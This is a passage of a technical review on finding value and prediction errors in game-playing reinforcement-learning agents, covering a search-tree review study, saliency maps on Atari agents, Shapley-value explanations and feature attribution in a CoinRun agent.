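Scores varied a lot among the 33 reviewers, one of whom scored 14 of the 20 points. Together they found all ten errors, so a team of reviewers could do much better than one person. But they also filed about 435 reports, and a team would have more false alarms to sort through.

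Precision can fall below 20% even when many of the reports are reasonable. Repeat reports of an error lower the score even when they are correct. The researchers had also told people, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem," which invited complaints about strategy that could never match the list. A report of a real error outside the ten on the list wouldn't have counted as correct either. About 70 of the review group's labels marked things that the person had checked and decided were fine, and these also lowered precision if they were counted as reports.

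### “Almost six times as likely”

Reviewers' mean recall was 2.9 times the comparison group's (0.233 against 0.080). Khanna and colleagues write that reviewers were, on average, almost six times as likely to find any particular error, but that figure (5.889) is an average odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities.

The odds of finding an error are the probability of finding it divided by the probability of missing it. If 40% of one group and 10% of another find a particular error, the first group is four times as likely to find it, but its odds of finding it are six times as high (0.40/0.60 against 0.10/0.90).

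Averaging over errors can raise the figure further, because the odds ratio becomes very large when hardly anyone in the comparison group finds an error. If 10 of 33 reviewers find an error and 1 of 32 people in the comparison group does, the odds ratio is 13.5. If 2 of the 32 do, it drops to 6.5. No one in the comparison group found the missing Marine, so the odds ratio for that error is undefined.

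Converting the two mean recalls to odds gives a ratio of about 3.5, so using odds explains only a small part of the gap between 2.9 and 5.9. Most of the rest probably comes from calculating a ratio for each error and then averaging. For someone deciding whether to use the procedure, the most useful figure is the difference in recall, about one and a half more errors found out of ten.

### What produced the improvement

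The experiment assigned people to groups at random and showed both groups the same trees, so it is good evidence that the procedure helped. It doesn't show which part helped, because the reviewers answered extra questions, worked row by row and could label what they found. They also spent significantly more time on both decisions, so some of the improvement may come from looking longer. Their ratings of how demanding the work was did not differ significantly from the other group's.

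Filing more reports also gave the reviewers more chances to mark the right place by luck, and a correct location earns half the points. Luck alone would have raised their recall but not their precision. Their higher precision is therefore weak evidence against that explanation, because the difference was barely significant.

The labels hint at how the successful reviewers worked. People who used labels about the agent's predictions, counting or game concepts tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.54. One of these reviewers noted that the tree showed six Marines where there should have been nine. Another went through the predicted states one by one and opened the branches below any that looked suspicious. But people who already understood the tree better may have written better labels as a result, and the comparison group had no labels to compare with.

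Alan Fern, one of the researchers, said in *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (Frandzel, 2022) that good tools for visualising AI systems are "only part of the story". The experiment supports this, since the amount of structure in the task made a large difference to how many errors people found in the same tree.

The experiment doesn't measure how much the tree helped, because no group worked without one or with another type of explanation. The scoring required people to mark the error's location in the tree, which someone looking at a heat map of the game screen could not do. A fair comparison would need a task that people could do with or without the tree, such as predicting in which situations the agent will play badly.

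### The same agent with and without its tree

An earlier study, *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), varied the explanation but had no list of known errors. In it, 22 students used the review procedure. Eleven could explore the tree of predicted states, while the rest saw only the candidate purchases and their estimated values, which is all an agent without a dynamics model could provide. Both displays came from the same agent, so the decisions were identical.

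The researchers counted written statements that clearly drew on the explanation. The group with the tree made 48, and the group without it made 20. Ten of the eleven people with the tree made at least one such statement, compared with five of the eleven without it. For statements that reported a flaw or confusion, the counts were 9 and 4.

The nine reports from people with the tree also differed in kind from the four from people without it. In all four of the latter, people objected to the agent's strategy, such as its leaving money unspent at wave 36. People with the tree could also dispute particular predictions. One wrote, "Only 2 immortals were created. Prediction of marines was wrong."

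A reader has much less to check in an estimated value than in a predicted number of Marines, and people in both early studies asked where the values came from. But the study had only 22 people and no answer key, so we can't tell how many of the nine reports were correct.

Some of the objections also show how a reader can mistake a sound prediction for an error. One person pointed out that the agent had expected an attack in the bottom lane, but the attack came in the top lane. Minimax assumes that the enemy will make the purchase that is worst for the agent, so if the enemy buys something else, the game doesn't test the predicted state. To find a transition error this way, the reader must look at the branch with the purchases that both players actually made, which the display may not include.

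People also used the tree less than its designers had hoped. Of the 21 people whose screen recordings survived, ten only panned and zoomed without opening another branch, so they would not have seen an error outside the default view.

### From two decisions to a whole game

Later projects have applied the idea to other tasks. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (2022), Dodge, Anderson and colleagues had people rank deliberately altered agents, to study how someone might choose which agent to rely on. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes an "After-Action Explanation" to help people understand an AI teammate. The software company Kitware includes review tools in *MIXTAPE*, its system for examining groups of agents that learn together.

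For someone looking for errors in a single agent, a more immediate problem is choosing which decisions to examine. Khanna and colleagues chose the two decisions because those decisions contained errors, which nobody can do with a new agent. *Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for making this choice. It starts with charts of the whole game, which show the health of the bases, the soldiers in each lane and the estimated win probability of every candidate purchase. The user picks a decision from the charts, predicts what the agent will do there, watches what it does, and only then opens the tree. A form with review questions accompanies each stage.

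Tabatabai and colleagues illustrate the tool with an imagined user, Jane, and report no test with real users. Jane examines a lost game and sees that the enemy began to outnumber the agent in the bottom lane at decision 11. At decision 12, the agent bought soldiers for the top lane, and its search tree estimated a 98 to 99% chance of winning for most purchases. She concludes that the agent underestimated the threat.

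Jane may be right, but a loss after a 98% win forecast is weak evidence of a value error when the reviewer picked the game because the agent lost it. Even if the forecast is perfectly accurate, the agent will lose one time in fifty, and a review of lost games will turn up those losses. She would need to replay the position many times to know.

At decision 13, she finds two purchases that differ by one Marine, with estimated chances of winning of 98.7% and 0.5%. She blames the dynamics model for being too sensitive to Marines. Khanna and colleagues listed an error of almost the same form but classed it as a value error. Comparing the predicted states in the tree's two branches can distinguish these diagnoses. If the states are nearly identical, the gap in the estimates comes from the value function. If they differ greatly, the dynamics model is more likely to be wrong. Both models may be right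 if one Marine really does decide the game.

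## Saliency maps on Atari agents

Anyone who knows the rules of Tug of War can check its agent's predictions, because they are about named quantities such as base health. Most agents that play Atari video games make no such predictions. They take in the pixels of the screen and have no dynamics model or search tree. For each frame, the network outputs only a score for each action and, in many agents, an estimate of the state's value. An examiner can't use the game's rules to check a value estimate of 2.0, but can find out which parts of the screen it depends on and show them as a heat map over the frame. If the estimate depends on something irrelevant, or hardly changes when an enemy comes near, it may be wrong.

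These saliency maps divide credit among parts of the input. (Attribution can also go to features inside the network, as in work on an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun.)

### Three ways to compute a map

Gradient saliency, also known as Jacobian saliency, uses calculus. For each pixel $x_i$ of a frame $I$, it measures how fast the value estimate changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter:

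$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial V(I)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

One backward pass through the network, as in training, gives this number for every pixel. The same calculation works for an action's score. This method is limited because a derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes. A network can be very sensitive to faint speckle that no real frame contains, and the map then highlights areas that mean nothing to a person.

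Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps generally poor and removed information from the frame instead. Their method, perturbation saliency, blurs a small patch, runs the network on the altered frame and measures how much the output changes. Let $A$ be a blurred copy of the whole frame, and let $M$ be a mask that gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, highest at the centre of the patch and fading outwards. The altered frame is

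$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Near the centre the altered frame is mostly blur, and far from it the frame is almost unchanged. The patch's saliency for the value estimate and for the policy is then

$$S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(I) - V(I')\right)^2 \qquad S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert u(I) - u(I')\right\rVert^2$$

where $u$ is the list of raw scores that the network gives the actions before it converts them into probabilities. The agents' frames measure 80 by 80 pixels. Greydanus and colleagues blurred a patch around every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 altered frames for a single map. They drew the policy's saliency in blue and the value estimate's in red.

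Suppose an agent playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, estimates the value of a frame at 2.0. Blurring the ball lowers the estimate to 1.4, so the ball's saliency is half the squared change, $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6^2 = 0.18$. Blurring a corner of the wall lowers the estimate to 1.9, so the corner's saliency is 0.005. Because the change is squared, the ball appears 36 times as bright as the corner, although blurring it changed the estimate only six times as much. Squaring also removes the sign, so the ball's saliency would still be 0.18 if blurring it had raised the estimate to 2.6.

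The policy formula can give a patch positive saliency even when blurring it doesn't change the agent's behaviour. For example, if a blur raises the raw scores of all four actions by 1, the action probabilities stay the same, but the patch gets a saliency of 2. Greydanus and colleagues used the raw scores because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities.

Object saliency, which Iyer and colleagues proposed in 2018, scores whole objects. A program finds each object by comparing the frame with stored pictures, covers it with the background colour, and records the change in the Q-value of the agent's chosen action, $Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)$, where $s'$ is the altered frame. A score for an object such as a ghost is easier to relate to the game than a score for a patch of pixels, but someone must supply the pictures.

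### Maps that explain one move

In chess, removing a queen changes the value of nearly every move. A map based on the total change therefore marks the queen as important even when she has nothing to do with the move that the program chose. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA to avoid this. It converts the Q-values of all the moves into shares that add up to 1 and measures how much the chosen move's share falls when a piece disappears. Call this fall $\Delta p$. The method also measures how much the other moves' shares change relative to one another and turns the answer into a number $K$, which is 1 if they don't change and approaches 0 as they change more. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two,

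$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

which is low if either is low. If three moves have Q-values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 and removing the queen lowers each by 0.8, the object method gives the queen a saliency of 0.8. SARFA gives her 0, because the shares stay the same.

This makes sense for explaining a move, but it discards the change in estimated value, which matters most for finding value errors. Losing a queen, for example, should lower the estimated value of the position.

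Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, some without a map and some with a map of the correct move. The players solved 56.7% of the puzzles without a map and 72.4% with SARFA's maps. The older maps made them worse: they solved 40.8% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method and 24.6% with object saliency. (Puri and colleagues describe the object maps as marginally better than none, but their own figures show the opposite, and those players were also the slowest.)

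A misleading map can therefore do more harm than no map. But the puzzles test whether a map is a useful hint when the program is right, and a person looking for errors needs help when it is wrong. A second comparison has the same limitation. Three experts marked the important pieces in each of 100 puzzles, and Puri and colleagues scored the maps by how closely they matched the experts' choices. If a program had found the right move for a bad reason, an accurate map would have matched those choices less closely and scored lower.

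### Agents that read the answer off the screen

The best experimental evidence for saliency maps comes from a test on agents with a deliberately planted flaw. Greydanus and colleagues added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The brightness of these pixels encoded the move that a strong expert agent was most likely to make. They then trained new agents to imitate the expert, which these agents could do by reading the hints and ignoring the game. Control agents were trained the same way, but with random hint pixels.

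After three million frames of training, all the agents scored at least as well as the human baselines, and the researchers couldn't tell the two types apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games. Relying on the hints is a silent error, and the agent would presumably start losing points if the hints disappeared.

To see whether people without expertise could also spot the flaw, the researchers surveyed 31 students. Each student watched videos of one flawed agent and one control agent playing Breakout, answered questions, and then watched the same videos with saliency maps. Converted from percentages to people, the answers about which agent had the more robust strategy were:

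| Answer | Videos only | Videos with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| Agent that relied on hints | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

With the maps, 21 of the 31 also named the hint pixels as the flawed agent's main source of information. Because every student saw the plain videos first, some of the improvement may have come from watching twice. And 13 students still gave the wrong answer or couldn't decide, even though the flaw was very visible, since the hint pixels stayed in a fixed place and clearly weren't part of the game. If an agent instead overrates positions where two enemies approach at once, no fixed spot on the screen reveals the flaw.

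Greydanus and colleagues also used saliency maps on agents whose flaws they hadn't planted. In Ms. Pacman, several half-trained agents kept running into ghosts. The maps showed that their policies depended on the corridors where Pacman had already eaten the dots, apparently as a clue to Pacman's position, and hardly at all on the ghosts. This led the researchers to look at the rewards, where they noticed that being caught brought a reward of zero rather than a penalty. The missing penalty plausibly explains the behavior, but they didn't report training an agent with a penalty to confirm it.

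Their interpretation of a Pong agent is less well supported. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While the ball approached, the map highlighted almost nothing but the agent's own paddle. The researchers concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that works against this predictable opponent, and wasn't robust. But the network retains information from earlier frames, and their method blurs only the current one. If the network has already encoded the ball's path, the agent could depend on the ball and still barely react when the ball is blurred in one frame. Changing the opponent's behaviour would have tested the claim directly.

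### Moving the tunnel instead of blurring it

Untested interpretations like this were normal. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about how an agent behaves. These papers contained 46 claims, including eight from Greydanus and colleagues. Forty offered an explanation of the behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment.

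In one of those three, Rupprecht and colleagues generated pictures of the states in which an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest rated each action most highly. For every action, many of the pictures showed low oxygen, even though surfacing is the only sensible choice when oxygen is low. They suspected that the agent hadn't learned to resurface, so they followed up by letting it play several games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

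Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses of their own. They used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man.

In Breakout, a good player digs a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces behind the wall and destroys many bricks. The tunnel was highly salient, which fits the popular explanation that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should also be salient. But the tunnel's saliency weakened when the researchers slid the bricks to the left and grew when they slid them to the right. Because a tunnel's usefulness could depend on where the ball and paddle are, they also moved those and mirrored the whole scene. The original saliency pattern still did not hold. What the agent had learned was tied to a place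 on the screen, which a single saliency map did not show.

Surprisingly, the Amidar maps highlighted the score display. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. The agent collected less reward, usually because it died early, and the size of the drop depended on the alteration. Yet the saliency of the score hardly differed from that in a normal game. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 across the four alterations.

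Atrey and colleagues write that only one of these correlations is statistically significant, but their appendix gives very small p-values for three of the four. The discrepancy matters little, because even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Part of that correlation may also be an artefact, because when an agent died early, the researchers set its saliency to zero for the remaining steps. This links saliency to reward regardless of what the map shows.

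The Amidar map correctly showed that the score affects how this agent plays, and someone who had never looked at a map might not have thought of altering the score. But the map couldn't show how the agent used the score or how much a wrong score would worsen its play, and it took an experiment to find out.

The last hypothesis, which came from watching videos, was that enemies are more salient when they are close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, saliency had no significant relation to distance for three of the five enemies. For one enemy the correlation was −0.275, which fits the hypothesis, and for another it was 0.119, which contradicts it. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away themselves, every correlation lay between −0.063 and 0.039 and none was significant, so distance wasn't the cause of the one correlation that had fit the hypothesis.

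These tests are more trustworthy than the maps, although a saliency map also comes from an experiment, in which someone alters pixels and observes the output. Blurring a patch produces a frame that the game could never draw. The network has never trained on such frames, so its output may change because the patch matters or because the frame is unfamiliar. The blur also doesn't correspond to any change in the game. Blurring the ball doesn't move it, for example, so nobody can say how much the value estimate *should* change.

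If the experimenter changes the game state instead, the game draws the new frame, and the agent could see that frame in normal play if the new state is reachable. The game's rules often imply how the agent's output should respond. Most usefully, the agent can keep playing from the new state, so the experimenter can compare its choices with the reward it gets.

Changing the game's state has problems too. It requires a game that can be edited, and it can alter more than the experimenter intended. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

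Atrey and colleagues therefore call saliency maps exploratory rather than explanatory. A map can suggest a hypothesis, but many explanations fit the same map, and an observer who expects the agent to aim will tend to read aiming into it. They recommend stating each hypothesis so that an experiment could refute it. The hypothesis should name the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that follows.

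### Maps of randomised networks

A map could mislead in a more basic way, by not reflecting the network at all. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested five methods for this problem on four games, using 1,000 frames from each. Two were SARFA and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The other three came from image classification. Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square at a time with a fixed colour, RISE covers many random areas at once and averages the results, and LIME hides whole segments of the image and fits a simple model to the network's responses.

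The first test is a "sanity check" that Adebayo and colleagues had devised for image classifiers. The experimenter replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and computes a new saliency map after each layer. This erases what the network learned in those layers, so the new maps should look very different from the original. If they don't, the original map can't have shown much about what the network had learned.

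Most of the methods passed. Greydanus and colleagues' method did poorly on the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into a number for each action. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the method's formula, which adds up the changes across all actions. A blur that disturbs many internal features will shift the outputs under almost any output weights, learned or random. When they counted only the change in the chosen action's output, the maps depended much more on the learned weights. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them made little difference. Huber and colleagues' agents output only Q-values, so the result doesn't apply directly to Greydanus and colleagues' red value maps, which use a single output.

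This check is easy to pass, so Huber and colleagues added an insertion metric. It starts from an entirely black or random-noise frame. At each step it uncovers 84 pixels, about 1.2% of the frame, most salient first, and feeds the result to the network. If the map ranks the important pixels highest, the output for the agent's original action should rise early, and the area under the curve should be large. They measured the Q-value, to see whether a map captures how good the state is, and separately the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the state's overall value.

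The table gives the mean area when the starting frame is black. For LIME it shows the best of three versions, and the last column is for maps made of random numbers.

| Game and output | Occlusion | Greydanus and colleagues | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
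| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

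Occlusion and LIME did best on the Q-value, and SARFA did best on the advantage in every game except Breakout. That fits SARFA's design, which ignores changes that affect all actions alike. The researchers saw no SARFA map that marked the game's score as relevant, while the other methods regularly marked it. Someone who relied on SARFA could have missed the Amidar agent's dependence on its score.

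However, the ranking depends on the starting frame and the colour used to cover the squares. When the starting frame was random noise instead of black, Occlusion's result for the Q-value in Pac-Man dropped from 3.08 to 0.54, below the 0.85 of a random map. Covering the squares in grey instead of black raised it to 2.98, but with grey squares the method did about as badly as a random map when the starting frame was black. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat every method in the table for the advantage when the starting frame was noise. The researchers had also tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chosen ones that did well on this metric, so the table shows the methods at close to their best. The agent never sees a black or noisy frame in play, so the objection to blurring applies here too.

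### A faithful map of a wrong value

Even if someone solved all these problems and produced a map that was perfectly faithful to the network, it would show exactly what the value estimate depends on but not whether the estimate is right.

Take the Breakout agent from the worked example, whose estimate falls from 2.0 to 1.4 when the ball blurs. The average return from that frame might really be 2.0, or it might be 1.2. The map is the same in both cases, because the return doesn't appear in the formula. And if the value function overrates every state by a constant $c$, the constant cancels:

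$$\left(V(I) + c\right) - \left(V(I') + c\right) = V(I) - V(I')$$

A value function that is too high by 5 everywhere has the same perturbation map as one that is exactly right. Gradient maps don't reveal this error either, since the derivative of a constant is zero. Neither does SARFA, if all the Q-values are too high by the same amount.

A map can point to a possible error when the estimate depends on something it shouldn't, like the hint pixels, or doesn't depend on something it should, like the ghosts. The person reading the map must already know what should matter, and an unusual dependence isn't always a mistake. In a game that always unfolds in the same way, the score reflects how far the game has progressed, so an estimate that uses it may be accurate. A map can also look fine when the estimate is wrong, because a value function can react strongly to a ghost, as it should, and still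 rate the position far too highly.

The Seaquest example is a good hint of a value error but doesn't prove one. The deaths by suffocation prove that the agent makes bad decisions, but its value estimates could still be right, because a low estimate when the oxygen is low would be correct for an agent that never surfaces. Checking this would require comparing the estimates with the returns in those states.

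None of these experiments measured recall or precision as Khanna and colleagues did for search trees. The hint pixels were a single flaw that the researchers placed where a saliency map would reveal it. Atrey and colleagues' three hypotheses don't provide a measure of precision either, because the team picked behaviours that looked odd or interesting or were already popular.

### Shapley values

The methods so far mostly remove one thing at a time, which can go wrong when several things do the same job. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. A bill that all three support would still pass if any one of them dropped out, so removing one party at a time would suggest that no party matters. But any two parties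 form a majority and no party has one alone, so all three have equal power. The alternative is to use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, which gives each party a credit of one third.

It does this by considering every subset of the parties. With $F$ for the full set of players and $v(C)$ for what a subset $C$ achieves, player $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\left[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\right]$$

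which is the average amount that the player adds when the players join one by one in random order. To explain a value estimate, the players are the features of the state, and $v(C)$ is the average estimate over the states that the agent visits in which the features in $C$ have their current values. This uses only real states, so it avoids the strange frames that blurring creates.

In Beechey and colleagues' main example, a vehicle passes two road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. The true value is 8 at the first sign and 9 at the second. The vehicle visits them equally often, so the average estimate is 8.5 when neither feature is known. Either feature alone identifies the sign. If the estimates are correct, direction and distance therefore share the difference between 8.5 and 8 equally, and each gets a credit of −0.25 at the first sign.

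If the value function is wrong and estimates 12 and 13, the average is 12.5, the gap at the first sign is still −0.5, and each feature still gets −0.25. Shapley values divide the difference between an estimate and the average estimate among the features, so, like blurring a patch, they can't reveal an error that shifts every estimate by the same amount.

Averaging over real states can also give credit to features that the agent doesn't use. The vehicle steers by direction alone, but when Beechey and colleagues explain its first turn this way, direction and distance get equal credit because either one is enough to predict the turn. The hint-pixel agents would pose the same problem. The hints and the rest of the screen both indicate the expert's move, so they would probably share the credit, and the flaw that the blurred maps exposed would be harder to see. Filling in unknown features independently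 of the known ones avoids this problem, because a feature that doesn't affect the network's output gets no credit. However, this method can combine values that never occur together, which brings back the strange inputs.

Beechey and colleagues also separate explaining a prediction of the return from explaining the return itself, which earlier work tended to mix up. At the first sign, both turns lead to the goal by equally long routes, so neither feature affects the actual return, and both get zero credit for it. A feature that strongly influences the estimate but not the return could point to an error, but it doesn't have to, since the distance to the goal can be a good basis for a forecast without affecting how the vehicle drives. Anyone who has measured the returns needed for this comparison can subtract them from the estimates directly.

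Calculating Shapley values exactly is infeasible for Atari frames, because an image of 6,400 pixels has $2^{6400}$ subsets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, make the method practical for larger problems by training one network to estimate $v(C)$ and another to estimate the Shapley values. They prove that the estimates are exact if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution. In practice, both networks may contain errors of their own.

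The newer methods therefore improve how credit is divided but don't change the conclusion about saliency maps. The wider literature contains little evidence against that conclusion. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews work up to 2024 and finds that most methods that explain single decisions by feature importance still use saliency maps. Of 238 papers in the field, only 55 compare their method with another explanation method, and only 55 include a user study. The survey also describes a recent benchmark that scores feature-importance methods on fidelity, stability and computing time. A method could score well on all three even if the value estimate it explains is wrong.

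## Attribution inside the value function of a CoinRun agent

A heat map over the pixels shows which part of the screen a value estimate depends on but not what the network detected there. A bright patch around a yellow smudge could mean that the network mistook the smudge for a coin or used it as a landmark. To tell such cases apart, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, divided the credit for a value estimate among features inside the network.

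The agent plays CoinRun, a platform game in which it must jump past enemies, lava and fixed buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates each level at random. The agent sees one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time, with two small squares in a corner whose shades encode its speed, and it has no memory of earlier images. A single network outputs both a policy and a value estimate. The agent draws its actions from the policy and doesn't use the value estimate while playing. But both outputs depend on the same layers for recognising objects, so misrecognising an object can distort both.

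The coin is the only reward, so the value is the probability of completing the level, discounted by 0.999 per step. If the agent is certain to reach the coin in 51 steps, the correct estimate is 0.95.

### Eight features from one layer

Hilton and colleagues worked with the third of the network's five convolutional layers. This layer divides the image into a grid and computes 32 numbers, called channels, at each position. To reduce them to a few features, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation. They ran a few thousand game images through the network and stacked the results in a matrix $X$ with one row per image and position and one column per channel. The method then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

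$$X \approx WH$$

With eight features, $H$ has eight rows, each containing the weights that combine the 32 channels into one feature. $W$ gives the strength of each feature at each position of each image. In this network, most rows of $H$ put almost all their weight on a single channel.

The factorisation doesn't name the features, so Hilton and colleagues labelled them by hand. They first tried to generate images that activate a feature as strongly as possible, but got only clouds of colour. They then looked at the patches of real game images where each feature responded most strongly, and chose labels such as "coin" or "buzzsaw obstacle".

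Such labels can mislead because they are based only on the strongest responses. The example patches for one feature all contain buzzsaws, but the feature often responds to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby. The coin feature also responds to one of the speed squares when the agent is running right at full speed.

### Dividing the estimate among the features

Let $A(x)$ be the layer's activations for image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. Multiplying each activation by the gradient of $F$ is a simple way to assign credit, but it fails when a feature's effect levels off. Suppose a coin feature adds 0.03 to the value estimate as its activation rises from 0 to 1, and adds nothing more above 1. At an activation of 3 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, even though the estimate would be 0.03 lower without it.

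Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), solves this problem. It scales all the activations up together from zero to their actual levels and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 0.03 for the first third of the path and zero for the rest. The average is 0.01, and multiplying it by the activation of 3 gives the coin its 0.03. (Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten points, which would give 0.027 here.)

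The method guarantees that the credits add up exactly to $V(x) - F(0)$, the difference between the estimate and the network's output when the whole layer is at zero. This property, called completeness, allowed the researchers to split an estimate by feature and screen position without losing any of it. They called positive credit "good news" and negative credit "bad news".

Completeness doesn't determine how features should share the credit. Suppose the network adds 0.04 only when it detects both a coin and a wall, so that $F = 0.04\,ab$ with both activations at 1. Raising both activations together from 0 gives each feature 0.02. Raising the coin first and then the wall gives the coin nothing and the wall 0.04. Both pairs of credits add up to 0.04, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that every such path satisfies completeness. The straight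 path was originally defended as the only method that meets certain requirements, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others have since found counterexamples. Their paper gives new sets of requirements that only the straight-path method meets.

Like a saliency map, the credits can't show whether the estimate itself is right.

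Hilton and colleagues got more useful features by factoring the attributions instead of the activations. This excludes channels that respond strongly to scenery but have no effect on the value. They first split the attributions into positive and negative parts, because the factorisation can't handle negative numbers. The final interface plays back a game and shows each feature's positive and negative attributions as colours over the image.

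### A buzzsaw hidden behind an enemy

The trained agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one failure, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw from view while the agent was in mid-air. The network had no memory, so it could not account for the hidden buzzsaw, and the agent drifted too far to the right. When the buzzsaw reappeared, it was too late to avoid it.

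The agent's misjudgment doesn't prove that its value function is wrong in the usual sense. There may be a buzzsaw behind the enemy in only a few of the images that look like this one, so a high estimate could be right on average. More training wouldn't let the network see through the enemy, but giving it a memory might help.

In another failure, the platform where the agent was going to land had moved below the edge of the screen. In a third, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, stepped off a box and landed on an enemy. The agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities, so bad luck often played a part too. Hilton and colleagues hand-picked these three cases, so the cases don't show how common each cause is.

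### Objects that were not there

Errors in the value function itself are harder to find because the agent may still complete the level. The researchers searched for them with generalised advantage estimation, a quantity that the training procedure already uses. It adds up the Bellman errors from one step onwards, with less weight on later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \delta_{t+k} \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

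They set $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ and looked at steps where the sum was unusually high or low. At such a step, either something unexpected happened or the estimates were off, and someone has to inspect the step to find out which.

The paper describes two cases in which the network detected an object that wasn't on the screen, and calls them hallucinations. In the first, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. Attribution traced the jump to the coin feature, which had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall. For an agent certain to succeed, the value would rise by the same amount if the coin moved from 51 steps away to 20.

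In the second case, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for one step, about the drop that a new one-in-ten risk of dying would cause. The agent's own figure, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw feature. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the agent's figure received more of the negative credit.

The estimate jumped and then returned one step later, which is good evidence of an error because nothing in the game had changed enough to justify it. The evidence for the cause is weaker, especially in the second case. Hilton and colleagues note that attribution behaves strangely on unusual frames. In the buzzsaw frame, most features received a lot of both positive and negative credit, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. Repainting the background behind the crouching agent and running the network again would have tested the diagnosis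 directly.

Neither error affected what the agent did. The search is also more likely to find brief errors like these, because a value function that stayed too high by a similar amount for many steps would produce no spike. The two examples don't show how many errors the method misses.

### Removing a feature from the network

Hilton and colleagues tested their reading of the features by editing the network. If the buzzsaw feature really is how the network detects buzzsaws, then an agent without it should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. To remove a feature with direction $v$, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

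$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

which deletes the part of each activation that lies along $v$. They did this once for buzzsaws and once for enemies moving left, and ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by the object it hit. In the last row, the network is unedited but the game doesn't draw the buzzsaws.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
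|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

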